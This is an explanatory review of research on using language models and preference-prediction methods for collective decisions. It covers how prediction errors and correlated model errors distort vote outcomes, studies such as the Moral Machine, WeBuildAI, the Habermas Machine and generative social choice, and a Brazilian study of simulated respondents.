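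The algorithm infers people's positions from their ratings, so a coordinated group could manipulate it. Half the group's accounts could rate like one camp and half like the other for a while, then all support the same note. The formula would count this as support from both sides. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies coordinated manipulation of the core algorithm and lists some of X's additional defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before confirming a note's status. The paper's analysis leaves these defences out, so it doesn't show how easily an attack would succeed on X itself.

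A single scale can miss divisions other than left and right. If contributors also divide by country, a note can win support from left and right while nearly everyone in one country rejects it. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X keeps one scale to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow.

### Demographic traits or past answers?

A town usually knows some traits of residents who have never voted, such as age and neighbourhood, but these tend to be weak predictors of what a particular person thinks. If 60 per cent of older residents oppose the bike lane and 60 per cent of younger ones support it, predictions based on age alone will be right only 60 per cent of the time, however much data the town has. Bose and colleagues make the same objection to sorting chatbot users into demographic groups, though they don't test it.

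The clearest comparison is the survey experiment by Park and colleagues in the last section, where a person's interview and survey answers improved predictions far more than demographic details did. This seems at odds with the failure of personal weights on Community Alignment. One likely reason for the difference is that interview and survey answers directly cover a person's circumstances and opinions, whereas a choice between two chatbot responses may depend on tone, length or chance. A council that can ask Farid only five questions should probably ask about issues related to the decision, and use demographic traits for residents it can't reach.

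### People unlike anyone in the training data

Some residents will hold views that no one in the sample shares, and the blends in *PAL* can't represent them. If one typical person wants 20 per cent of the vacant lot to be green and the other wants 60, every blend lies between those figures, so someone who wants 90 per cent gets a prediction based on 60. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding new typical people as the system runs.

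LoRe has a similar problem because its weights can't be negative. With one learned feature, it can't represent both people who like something and people who dislike it. In the simulation by Eldagla and colleagues it scored 51 per cent, and allowing negative weights raised the score to 89 per cent. Reward features also allow negative weights, so they can describe a new combination of known tastes, including an extreme one, but not a taste for something that no feature measures.

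Safeguards against noise, which pull estimates toward the average, also cause the largest errors for unusual people. Suppose residents put an average weight of +1 on greenery, and the method counts this average as five answers. If a new person's true weight is −1 and their answers reflect it exactly, the estimate is zero after five answers and still only −0.5 after fifteen. The average is a sensible starting point for most people, but it delays the correct prediction for this person. A measure of uncertainty may not reveal the problem either. In the method of Lee and colleagues, each extra answer narrows the range of positions, even if the answers are inconsistent with one another.

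More raters reduce the chance that a group is missing altogether, but only if the sample is random. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members. With 500 people, the chance is below 1 per cent.

Shared weights learned from one dataset can predict choices in another less accurately than an unadjusted pretrained model. In one test by Eldagla and colleagues, weights learned from Community Alignment predicted other choices in that dataset correctly 70.5 per cent of the time. Weights learned from PRISM predicted Community Alignment choices correctly 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the pretrained model without adjustment on either dataset. The two datasets differ in their questions and responses as well as their people, so the people may account for only part of the drop. A developer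 can separate these causes by keeping the questions the same and leaving out one whole country or community at a time.

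## How do errors in predicting individuals change the collective result?

The models in the last section often got a quarter to a third of real people's choices wrong. A council could accept these errors if the models misclassified equal numbers of supporters and opponents, because the errors would then cancel out.

Suppose the council uses a model to predict residents' votes on a bike lane and a Sunday parking fee. For the bike lane, every prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right. For the parking fee, the model correctly predicts the votes of 85 per cent of supporters but only 60 per cent of opponents.

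| Per 100 residents | Bike lane | Parking fee |
|---|---|---|
| True supporters | 60 | 45 |
| Supporters counted as opponents | 15 | 6.75 |
| Opponents counted as supporters | 10 | 22 |
| Predicted supporters | 55 | 60.25 |
| Correct predictions | 75 | 71.25 |

The bike lane keeps its majority, but its lead shrinks. The parking fee loses the real vote and wins the predicted one, although the model is nearly as accurate as before. If $p$ is the true share of supporters, and the model is right about a share $a$ of supporters and $b$ of opponents, predicted support is

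$$q = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, this becomes $\tfrac12 + (2a-1)(p-\tfrac12)$. Any accuracy above 50 per cent then keeps the right winner on average but pulls the result towards a tie. At 75 per cent accuracy the margin halves, so the council needs about four times as many randomly chosen residents. By the normal approximation used earlier, that is about 270 predicted votes, compared with 65 real votes.

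Using predictions for more residents makes the council more likely to get the wrong answer on the parking fee. With 25 random residents, it is wrong about 85 per cent of the time. This rises to 98 per cent with 100 residents, and with 400 the wrong answer is almost certain.

High accuracy in predicting individuals limits the error in the collective result but doesn't rule it out. If 15 predictions in 100 are wrong, predicted support can be off by 0 to 15 points, depending on how many of the errors cancel out. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used language models to predict how American survey respondents had voted in three presidential elections. About 85 per cent of the predictions were right, yet the predicted vote shares for some social groups were off by 10 points or more. Asking the model several times about each voter and taking its most common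 answer didn't reduce these errors, because repetition can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Turning probabilities into votes can also create one-sided errors. If a model correctly gives every resident a 55 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, counting each person's most likely vote produces 100 per cent support, while averaging the probabilities gives 55 per cent. Combining several models by majority vote has a similar problem. Suppose three residents all oppose a proposal, and each of three models is right about a different one of them. Each model predicts 67 per cent support. But for each resident, two of the three models are wrong, so the majority vote predicts 100 per cent support. Qi and colleagues prove that if the models' predicted shares are averaged instead, the error is never larger than the worst model's.

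### The Moral Machine

The first large attempt to vote with predicted preferences used data from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al.) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people. It described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many people and animals of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally.

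For each visitor, they fitted a weight for every number. The method resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into one, because a car with failing brakes would not have time to evaluate each set separately.

After the averaging, plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin all choose the same option, the one with the highest score under the averaged weights. This is because the averaged model treats everyone as varying randomly around the same preferences. A ranking that puts the higher-scoring of two options above the other is therefore at least as common as the same ranking with those two swapped, and under all four rules this helps the higher-scoring option. Removing losing options also leaves the Borda winner unchanged.

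This agreement offers limited reassurance, because averaging the weights resolves disagreements between people before the voting rule is applied. Suppose 60 residents give greenery a weight of +1 and 40 give it −2. The average is −0.2, so the averaged model picks the less green of two otherwise equal plans, while a majority vote would pick the greener one. In a small experiment on the same data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* avoids this problem by keeping a separate model for each country and combining the models' choices by vote.

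On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same winner as a Borda count of the individual models' rankings in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore lost little in this case. But both methods combine predictions, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas.

The evidence on the predictions themselves comes from simulated voters with ten weights each. With 20 voters and 30 comparisons from each, the fitted models elected the right option out of five 84.3 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of voters raised this to 89.3 per cent, as expected when errors are independent. Keeping 20 voters but using 100 comparisons from each raised it to 92.4 per cent. The real visitors supplied only about 14 comparisons each, from which 23 weights had to be estimated.

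### Food donations

The food-donation service of 412 Food Rescue had far fewer voters but much more data on each. For *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. They saw up to eight facts about each pair, such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Everyone answered 40 to 50 questions in a first session, and 13 people later answered another 50 to 100 to retrain their models.

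The learning step again fitted weights for each person, which was more accurate than using neural networks or decision trees. When 14 participants answered 50 new questions, their fitted models correctly predicted 83 per cent of the answers on average, ranging from 56 to 94 per cent for individuals. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and five of them preferred these to the fitted models.

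For each donation, 23 individual models rank all the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The participants chose the weights, which on average gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

*WeBuildAI* reran 1,760 past donations through the system. On a scale from 0 (every organisation gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one organisation gets them all), the system scored 42 and the staff's real decisions scored 68. The system also sent donations to poorer areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results are good for the charity, but they don't show that the system chose what the participants would have chosen, because it was compared with past staff decisions and not with a real vote.

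### Which voting rules tolerate prediction errors?

Work on the same project led to a general question about voting rules. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, call a rule robust if it is likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They assume that the errors follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a ranking $\sigma$ for someone whose true ranking is $\sigma^*$ is proportional to

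$$\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the true ranking, and one with two pairs reversed is a quarter as likely. Each voter has their own true ranking, all voters share the same $\varphi$, and the errors for different voters are independent.

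Under this model, neighbouring options swap more often than distant ones. The predicted order of two neighbours is right with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$. The individual models for the food charity predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. If that figure applied to neighbours, $\varphi$ would be 0.11, and options 30 places apart would almost never swap. Kahng and colleagues consider this too optimistic, so they treat the 90 per cent as the accuracy for options some distance apart, which implies noisier rankings.

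An example based on their proof shows how this noise affects different rules. Suppose there are ten possible uses for the vacant lot. Sixty per cent of residents rank the park first and housing second. The other 40 per cent rank housing first and the park last, and everyone agrees about the order of the remaining eight. With $\varphi$ at 0.5, the model predicts 84 per cent of pairs correctly, which is similar to the accuracy of the fitted models in *WeBuildAI*.

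| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who prefer the park to housing | 60% | 40% |
| Average Borda score of the park | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Average Borda score of housing | 8.4 | 7.6 |

A third of the predictions for the park's supporters put the park and housing in the wrong order, because these voters rank housing just below the park. The error rate is below 1 per cent for housing's supporters, who rank the park nine places below housing. These errors turn the park's majority into a minority, so any rule that follows majority contests whenever they give a consistent ranking, including Copeland and Kemeny, switches from the park to housing. As with the parking fee, adding voters only makes the switch more certain.

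Under the Borda count, housing wins both times. Swapping two neighbouring options in a ranking changes each one's score by one point, and large changes are rare. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that Borda reverses them falls exponentially with the number of voters. The proof doesn't show how large that gap must be in practice, so they also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. Reversals quickly became rare as the gap grew, even with noisy predictions. They simulated only Borda, using the same noise model as in the proof.

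Borda is robust here in that it gives the same answer as it would with perfect data. A council that wants the majority's choice still needs either real votes or better predictions of close preferences.

The noise model also excludes shared errors, which caused the wrong result on the parking fee. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so it would approve the fee too. Shared errors are a problem with any number of options. If participants in the food project cared about how much food an organisation throws away, which is not one of the recorded facts, all 23 models would leave it out, and the Borda count would add up the same error 23 times.

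### How many independent votes is a set of predictions worth?

Kish's design effect, which measured the value of many votes from the same people, also applies to correlated errors. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains, dividing the number of predictions, $n$, by the design effect gives the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors. However large $n$ becomes, the result can't exceed $1/\rho$.

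*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to each of 1,000 questions and scored each model 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs, so the nine votes were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.18, independent votes. With that correlation, no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent votes.

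| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Same task, different sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better chatbot response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each model kept its own error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. On the main task, all nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if they had voted independently. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual results and those expected from independent votes, and using only one model from each developer didn't help.

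Some of this correlation may come from questions that people find ambiguous, although human answers overlapped less. Assuming the people were interchangeable, Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

Other panels show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models that predicted share prices were equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

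The effective number doesn't fully determine how often a majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for voters who are each right with probability $p$:

$$P(\text{majority right}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The models on Kohli's main task were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, for which the formula gives 71 per cent. That is close to the real 72, though partly by luck, because the formula assumes two possible answers and the task had three. Suppose instead that the nine models all copied one answer on 39.1 per cent of two-answer questions and voted independently on the rest. The correlation would be the same, but the majority would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

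Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of models. In the food project, three staff members shared 46 per cent of the votes, or about 15 per cent for each of their models. Kish's formula gives the effective number as the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Even if the other 20 models had equal weights, the 23 models would be equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones, before accounting for any correlation between their errors. The other models' errors are therefore much less likely to cancel a mistake in one staff member's model.

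When a council predicts residents' votes, the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. The council can score a prediction +1 if it turns an opponent into a supporter, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 if it is right. The average score is the error in predicted support. Suppose a model is right about 75 per cent of 1,000 residents, and its errors average to zero over many past proposals. If the errors were independent, predicted support would typically miss by about 1.6 percentage points. If it actually misses by about 7 points, too high on some proposals and too low on others, the variance is about 20 times what independent errors would give. The 1,000 predictions then estimate support about as accurately as 50 independent ones would. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) compares variances in the same way and finds that five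 models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

The correlation between any two residents' errors in this example is only about 0.02, so the council would hardly notice it by comparing residents in pairs. The council should also check the average signed error over all the proposals. If a model always overstates support by 15 points, its errors hardly vary from one proposal to the next, so this comparison of variances would not reveal the bias. Correcting the bias requires real answers from some of the residents.

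## Do systems that write collective statements work for new groups and new questions?

The council chose the three uses for the vacant lot before anyone ranked them. Suppose it instead asks residents to each write a paragraph about the lot, and has a language model draft a statement that they might all accept. The model could write any statement, and people can't vote on all of them in advance, so the system has to predict how people would react to each draft.

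A council that publishes a collective statement might claim that the model predicts who will agree with it, that the participants like it, or that the whole town would endorse it. These claims need different evidence. Participants might like a statement because it is well written, even if the model predicts their opinions badly. And five participants could all like a statement that most of the town would reject.

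### Drafting a statement for a small group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to write consensus statements for groups of four or five people in the UK. Each person typed an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. One copy of the model used these opinions to draft 16 statements. A second copy, trained as a reward model, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft from that person's opinion alone. A welfare function then combined the predictions for each draft into a score, and the system showed the group the highest-scoring draft.

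The training data came from people who rated drafts from 1 to 7 for agreement and quality. The drafting model learned from statements rated highly for quality. The reward model learned to predict which of two statements a person with a given opinion would prefer, using about 10,000 pairs of ratings.

The welfare functions are power means, like those in the section on learned voting rules, and range from the average prediction to the lowest. In the experiments, changing the function did not reliably change how groups rated the winning statements. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the average had already raised the lowest ratings. Inaccurate predictions could also have hidden a difference. A council therefore can't assume that changing the welfare function will protect dissenters.

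### Topics the model had not seen

Bakker and colleagues had Chinchilla generate 3,500 questions from 152 handwritten examples, then removed those that were confusing, too technical or likely to provoke extreme views. They grouped the remaining 2,922 by topic, with 25 questions about taxing food in one group, for instance. They kept two sets of questions out of training for testing. One had 302 questions that made up 14 whole topics, and the other had 300 questions from the same topics as the training questions. Both tests also involved new people, because every session used newly recruited participants.

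In one experiment, people rated the model's statements alongside opinions written by others in their group. Their average rating was higher for the model's statements 78 per cent of the time on familiar topics and 76 per cent on new ones. When the comparison used each person's favourite statement and favourite opinion, the figures were 65 and 59.5 per cent. With fewer than 200 people in each test, a drop of 5.5 points is only just larger than chance would explain. Bakker and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system generalises without apparent loss. But other people's opinions are a weak comparison, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to win anyone over.

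The new topics may also have been less divisive. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* shows that groups split on 50.6 per cent of the familiar questions and 37.1 per cent of the new ones. Group size probably explains part of the difference, because groups had five members for the familiar topics and four for the new ones.

A more direct test of the reward model compares the full system with the same drafting model when it shows its first draft. Choosing among 16 drafts raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13 per cent on familiar topics and 30 per cent on new ones. The difference between these figures is within the margin of error. The reward model's predictions were only modestly useful on both kinds of topic, but there is no sign that they were less useful on new ones.

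The system sometimes wrote a statement from only three or four of the five opinions, without telling the group. People whose opinions it left out rated the statement about half a point lower for agreement than the others did, but similarly for quality, so the statements reflected what particular people had written. The half-point gap is also a rough measure of generalisation error, because the people left out are in the same position as residents who never took part. The evaluation excluded the roughly 31 per cent of participants who rated the same statement too inconsistently, so its results may not apply to people with unsettled views.

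### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this approach into a mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of public debate. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
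2. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements the group will see.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The model uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the system repeats the prediction and voting steps.
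6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as the voting rule. Suppose nine residents prefer a statement about a park to one about housing by 7 to 2, housing to a market by 6 to 3, and the market to the park by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to another. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain is as strong as its smallest majority. The chain from the park through housing to the market has a strength of 6, while the market's direct victory over the park has a strength of 5, so the park ranks above the market. The park also ranks above housing, with a strength of 7 against 5, so it wins.

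Near-copies of a statement can't split its vote under the Schulze method, so it avoids the Borda count's problem with paraphrases. But the method relies on majority contests between statements, and the previous section showed that prediction errors can reverse close ones. The real vote in step 4 reduces the effect of these errors, but it can't bring back a good statement that the predicted vote removed.

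Tessler and colleagues trained the system on data from 2,110 people and ran experiments with 5,734 participants in total. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six, trained one member of each to mediate, and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but people still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. The mediators were amateurs, and they had no critique round in this test. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

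The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups and included topics that were not in the training data. In all three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might simply have valued a statement more after working on it, so another 245 people wrote critiques and then compared statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. They ranked the ones that used them higher.

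The critiques also gave the minority more influence. Tessler and colleagues measured where each text fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the original statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

Groups were less divided afterwards. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators may have the same effect, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds they won.

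Finally, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They discussed nine issues online over three weeks and endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had. Their groups also became less divided. However, Tessler and colleagues had chosen issues that people in the training data considered important, so the assembly tested the system on new people but not on new topics.

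The assembly also shows less about the public than its representative membership suggests, because each small group received its own statements. If five randomly chosen residents all endorse a statement written in advance, the council can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 55 per cent of the town supports it. Even that figure would be too high here, because the machine wrote each statement to suit the people judging it.

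Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest reaching larger groups in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine could combine the tables' statements ten at a time until one remained. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But a view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table, and could disappear at the first stage. They also warn that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce short, bland statements, and call for experiments with this design.

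### Choosing several statements

A town divided over abortion may have no common statement worth publishing. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce a slate, a short list of statements that represents different views in proportion to their support. Their method uses two kinds of language-model query. A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query asks for the statement, among all possible ones, whose $r$th-highest rating within a group would be greatest.

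Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. The method finds the statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, matches it to the 20 who like it most, sets them aside and repeats with the other 80. If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This means no group of 20 people would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher while all rating their own matched statements below 5. The same holds for any other threshold.

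To see why, suppose 20 such people existed, and consider the first round in which the method set any of them aside. All 20 were still available at the start of that round, so there was a statement they would all rate at least 5. The method picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, so everyone it matched in that round must have rated their statement at least 5. That includes at least one member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

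For large populations, a second version puts the generative query to a random sample of order

$$k^4\left(d+\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of statements, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $d$ is a VC dimension that measures how many ways statements can divide people. The sample doesn't grow with the population, but $k^4$ makes it large. For five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 5,400 people, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The method must also predict everyone's ratings when it matches people to statements. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover residents like Farid, who have said nothing about their views.

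### How good were the answers?

No language model answers these queries perfectly. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 100 Americans who had written about abortion and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. The model received each person's writing and four of their ratings, and predicted the fifth. Its average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 83.3 per cent when two people had rated the same statement, so the model's accuracy didn't come only from identifying popular statements. But the model had been given a lot of information about each person's views on the issue, so this was a test of new statements, not of new people or issues.

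The generative query is harder to check, because nobody can search all possible statements for the best one. Fish and colleagues compared GPT-4o's statements for random groups of four with statements the members had written themselves. In 61 per cent of groups, GPT-4o's statement had a higher minimum rating than any of the members' statements. Taking the best of four attempts raised this to 79 per cent. However, GPT-4o also predicted these ratings. Using the same predictions to pick the best attempt and then to score it favours attempts whose predicted ratings are too high, so the real improvement may be smaller.

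### Asking people who had not contributed

Both versions of the paper include a stronger test, in which new people judged the finished slate. In the 2023 trial, 100 Americans described how much chatbots should adapt to their users, and the method produced five statements. Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their opinion. Fish and colleagues matched 20 of these people to each statement so as to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five of the 100 said their matched statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly".

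With 100 people, the 95 per cent interval for that combined figure of 93 per cent runs from about 86 to 97. It is less clear how much of this result is due to the method. Everyone was assigned a statement they rated at least as highly as any of the others, and four of the five statements emphasised privacy or control over personal data. No other slate was tested for comparison. In the first survey, GPT-4 wrote, without seeing anybody's answers, a statement about always offering an opt-out, and 49 of the 100 participants said it captured their view "perfectly". Participants were prepared differently in the two surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that high ratings were fairly easy to get on this topic.

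The 2024 trial on abortion was a harder test. The five statements ranged from clearly in favour of abortion rights to clearly against, and 84 of 100 new participants said their matched statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". Matched statements averaged 5.31 out of 6, compared with 2.74 for all ten statements in the survey, so people weren't agreeing with everything.

The other five statements came from a single request to GPT-4o, which received all 100 original participants' answers and wrote a slate directly. That slate did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and an average of 5.15. Fish and colleagues also tested each slate against the representation guarantee, using the other slate's statements as alternatives. The largest group with a complaint had five people for their own slate and nine for GPT-4o's, while a violation requires 20. Their method's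 advantage in this trial was small, but a council might still prefer it because its steps are explicit and it aims to meet the guarantee.

Both trials recruited people through an online survey platform and balanced the samples on a few characteristics, such as gender and, in the second trial, past vote. The trials provide evidence about people who hadn't contributed, but people who take paid surveys may differ from the public in other ways.

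### Which claim does each experiment support?

| Experiment | Known to be new to the model | Who judged | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues: best of 16 drafts against a first draft | People and questions, and topics in one test | Group members | The model predicts agreement |
| Bakker and colleagues: some opinions left out | People and questions | Group members, including those left out | Agreement extends beyond contributors |
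| Tessler and colleagues: machine against human mediators | People | Group members | Participants like the statement |
| Tessler and colleagues: citizens' assembly | People | Group members | Participants like the statement |
| Fish and colleagues: predicted ratings | Statements | Survey participants | The model predicts agreement |
| Fish and colleagues: finished slates | People | 100 new people in each trial | The public recognises its views in the slate |

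None of these experiments tested whether the public would endorse one collective statement. Someone who says that one of five statements represents them hasn't endorsed the other four, and a slate with statements for and against abortion rights doesn't settle what the law should be. The council could test whether the public endorses its final statement by showing it to a new random sample of residents. As with the bike lane, about 270 people would be enough if 55 per cent of the town supported the statement.

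### Endorsement and deliberation

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that even real endorsement isn't the same as deliberation, in which people give one another reasons and may revise what they want. Users of the Habermas Machine write twice and evaluate statements twice, always in private, and never have to defend a view to anyone who disagrees. The system treats preferences as something to predict and satisfy. It also counts agreement as success, although Habermas has called consensus unattainable and considers disagreement a legitimate outcome.

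Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every position in it. They also say that any real use of the machine should be part of a larger process with carefully selected participants. The machine doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can lead to a misinformed statement. In their 2026 paper, they accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy people can build face to face, but note that privacy may help people speak honestly.

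The reply is convincing about what a statement can contain, but endorsement is still a flawed score. Nearly everyone in town could endorse "The vacant lot should benefit the whole community", but that doesn't help the council choose between a park and housing. A statement that explains why residents disagree might get lower ratings but be more useful. A council should also check whether a statement answers the question, and whether people on each side recognise their own reasons in it.

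*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants must also be able to trace how a system used their contributions, challenge the result and change it. Tessler and colleagues (2026) similarly propose letting people see and correct predicted rankings during the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) instead reduces people's role by delegating deliberation to AI representatives. However, in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) found that groups of AI agents reached consensus more often than the human groups whose starting answers they had copied.

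## Can simulated respondents stand in for people who were not asked?

The systems in the last section all used things people had written or rated. A council with a small budget might ask only a minority of residents and have a language model answer for each of the others. Earlier sections covered mainly how well these simulated respondents predict individuals, but the council also needs to know whether they can estimate what the whole town thinks.

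### The Brazilian policy study

The strongest evidence in favour comes from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on the website Brazucracia saw pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a study of these choices by Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo, first published in 2024. The data cover 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices, about 33 per person.

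Researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, describing each person by traits such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. The four best were right 69 to 77 per cent of the time.

The main baseline assumes that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where the baseline gives no basis for choosing, the models were right 65 to 77 per cent of the time. But a model could do this just by learning which proposals are popular overall, which the baseline doesn't take into account. Changing which personal traits the models received made little difference to the collective results below, which suggests that they had learned more about the proposals than about the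 people.

For the collective result, the researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They measured how closely the win rates from a random sample of participants followed those from all 267, using $R^2$, the square of the correlation. With a 5 per cent sample, $R^2$ was about 30 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on this sample, had it predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, and added these predictions to the real choices. This raised $R^2$ to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, adding predictions raised $R^2$ by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

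Five per cent of 267 is about 13 people. If sampling error shrinks in the usual way as a sample grows, reaching an $R^2$ of 75 per cent would take about 70 real people. On this measure, the model made a sample of 13 people as informative as one of 70.

Gudiño-Rosero calls this augmentation and distinguishes several types, which correspond to the four prediction tasks in the first section.

| Type | What the model adds | Example from the town |
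|---|---|---|
| I | New people's votes on the same proposals | Farid on the bike lane |
| II A | Missing votes by people in the sample | Ben on the bike lane |
| II B | Votes on new proposals by people in the sample | Ana on the night bus |
| III | New people's votes on new proposals | Farid on the night bus |

The figures above are for Type I. Type II helped even more, possibly because the model could use a person's own choices as well as their traits.

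### What the Brazilian result leaves open

Thirteen people made about 436 choices, so each proposal appeared in about 13 of them. A win rate based on 13 comparisons has a typical error of about 14 percentage points, which makes the unaugmented sample easy to improve on. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same choices would probably have reduced this noise by accounting for the strength of the proposals each one was compared with. The study compares augmented samples only with raw win rates, so it's unclear how much of the gain required a language model.

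$R^2$ also doesn't detect some errors that matter to a council. Suppose three proposals have true win rates of 40, 50 and 60 per cent, and a model predicts 10, 50 and 90. $R^2$ is 100 per cent because the predicted and true rates lie on a straight line, but the model predicts a near-consensus where there is only a mild preference. Even correct win rates don't show whether a majority supports a proposal, since an unpopular proposal can beat others that are even less popular.

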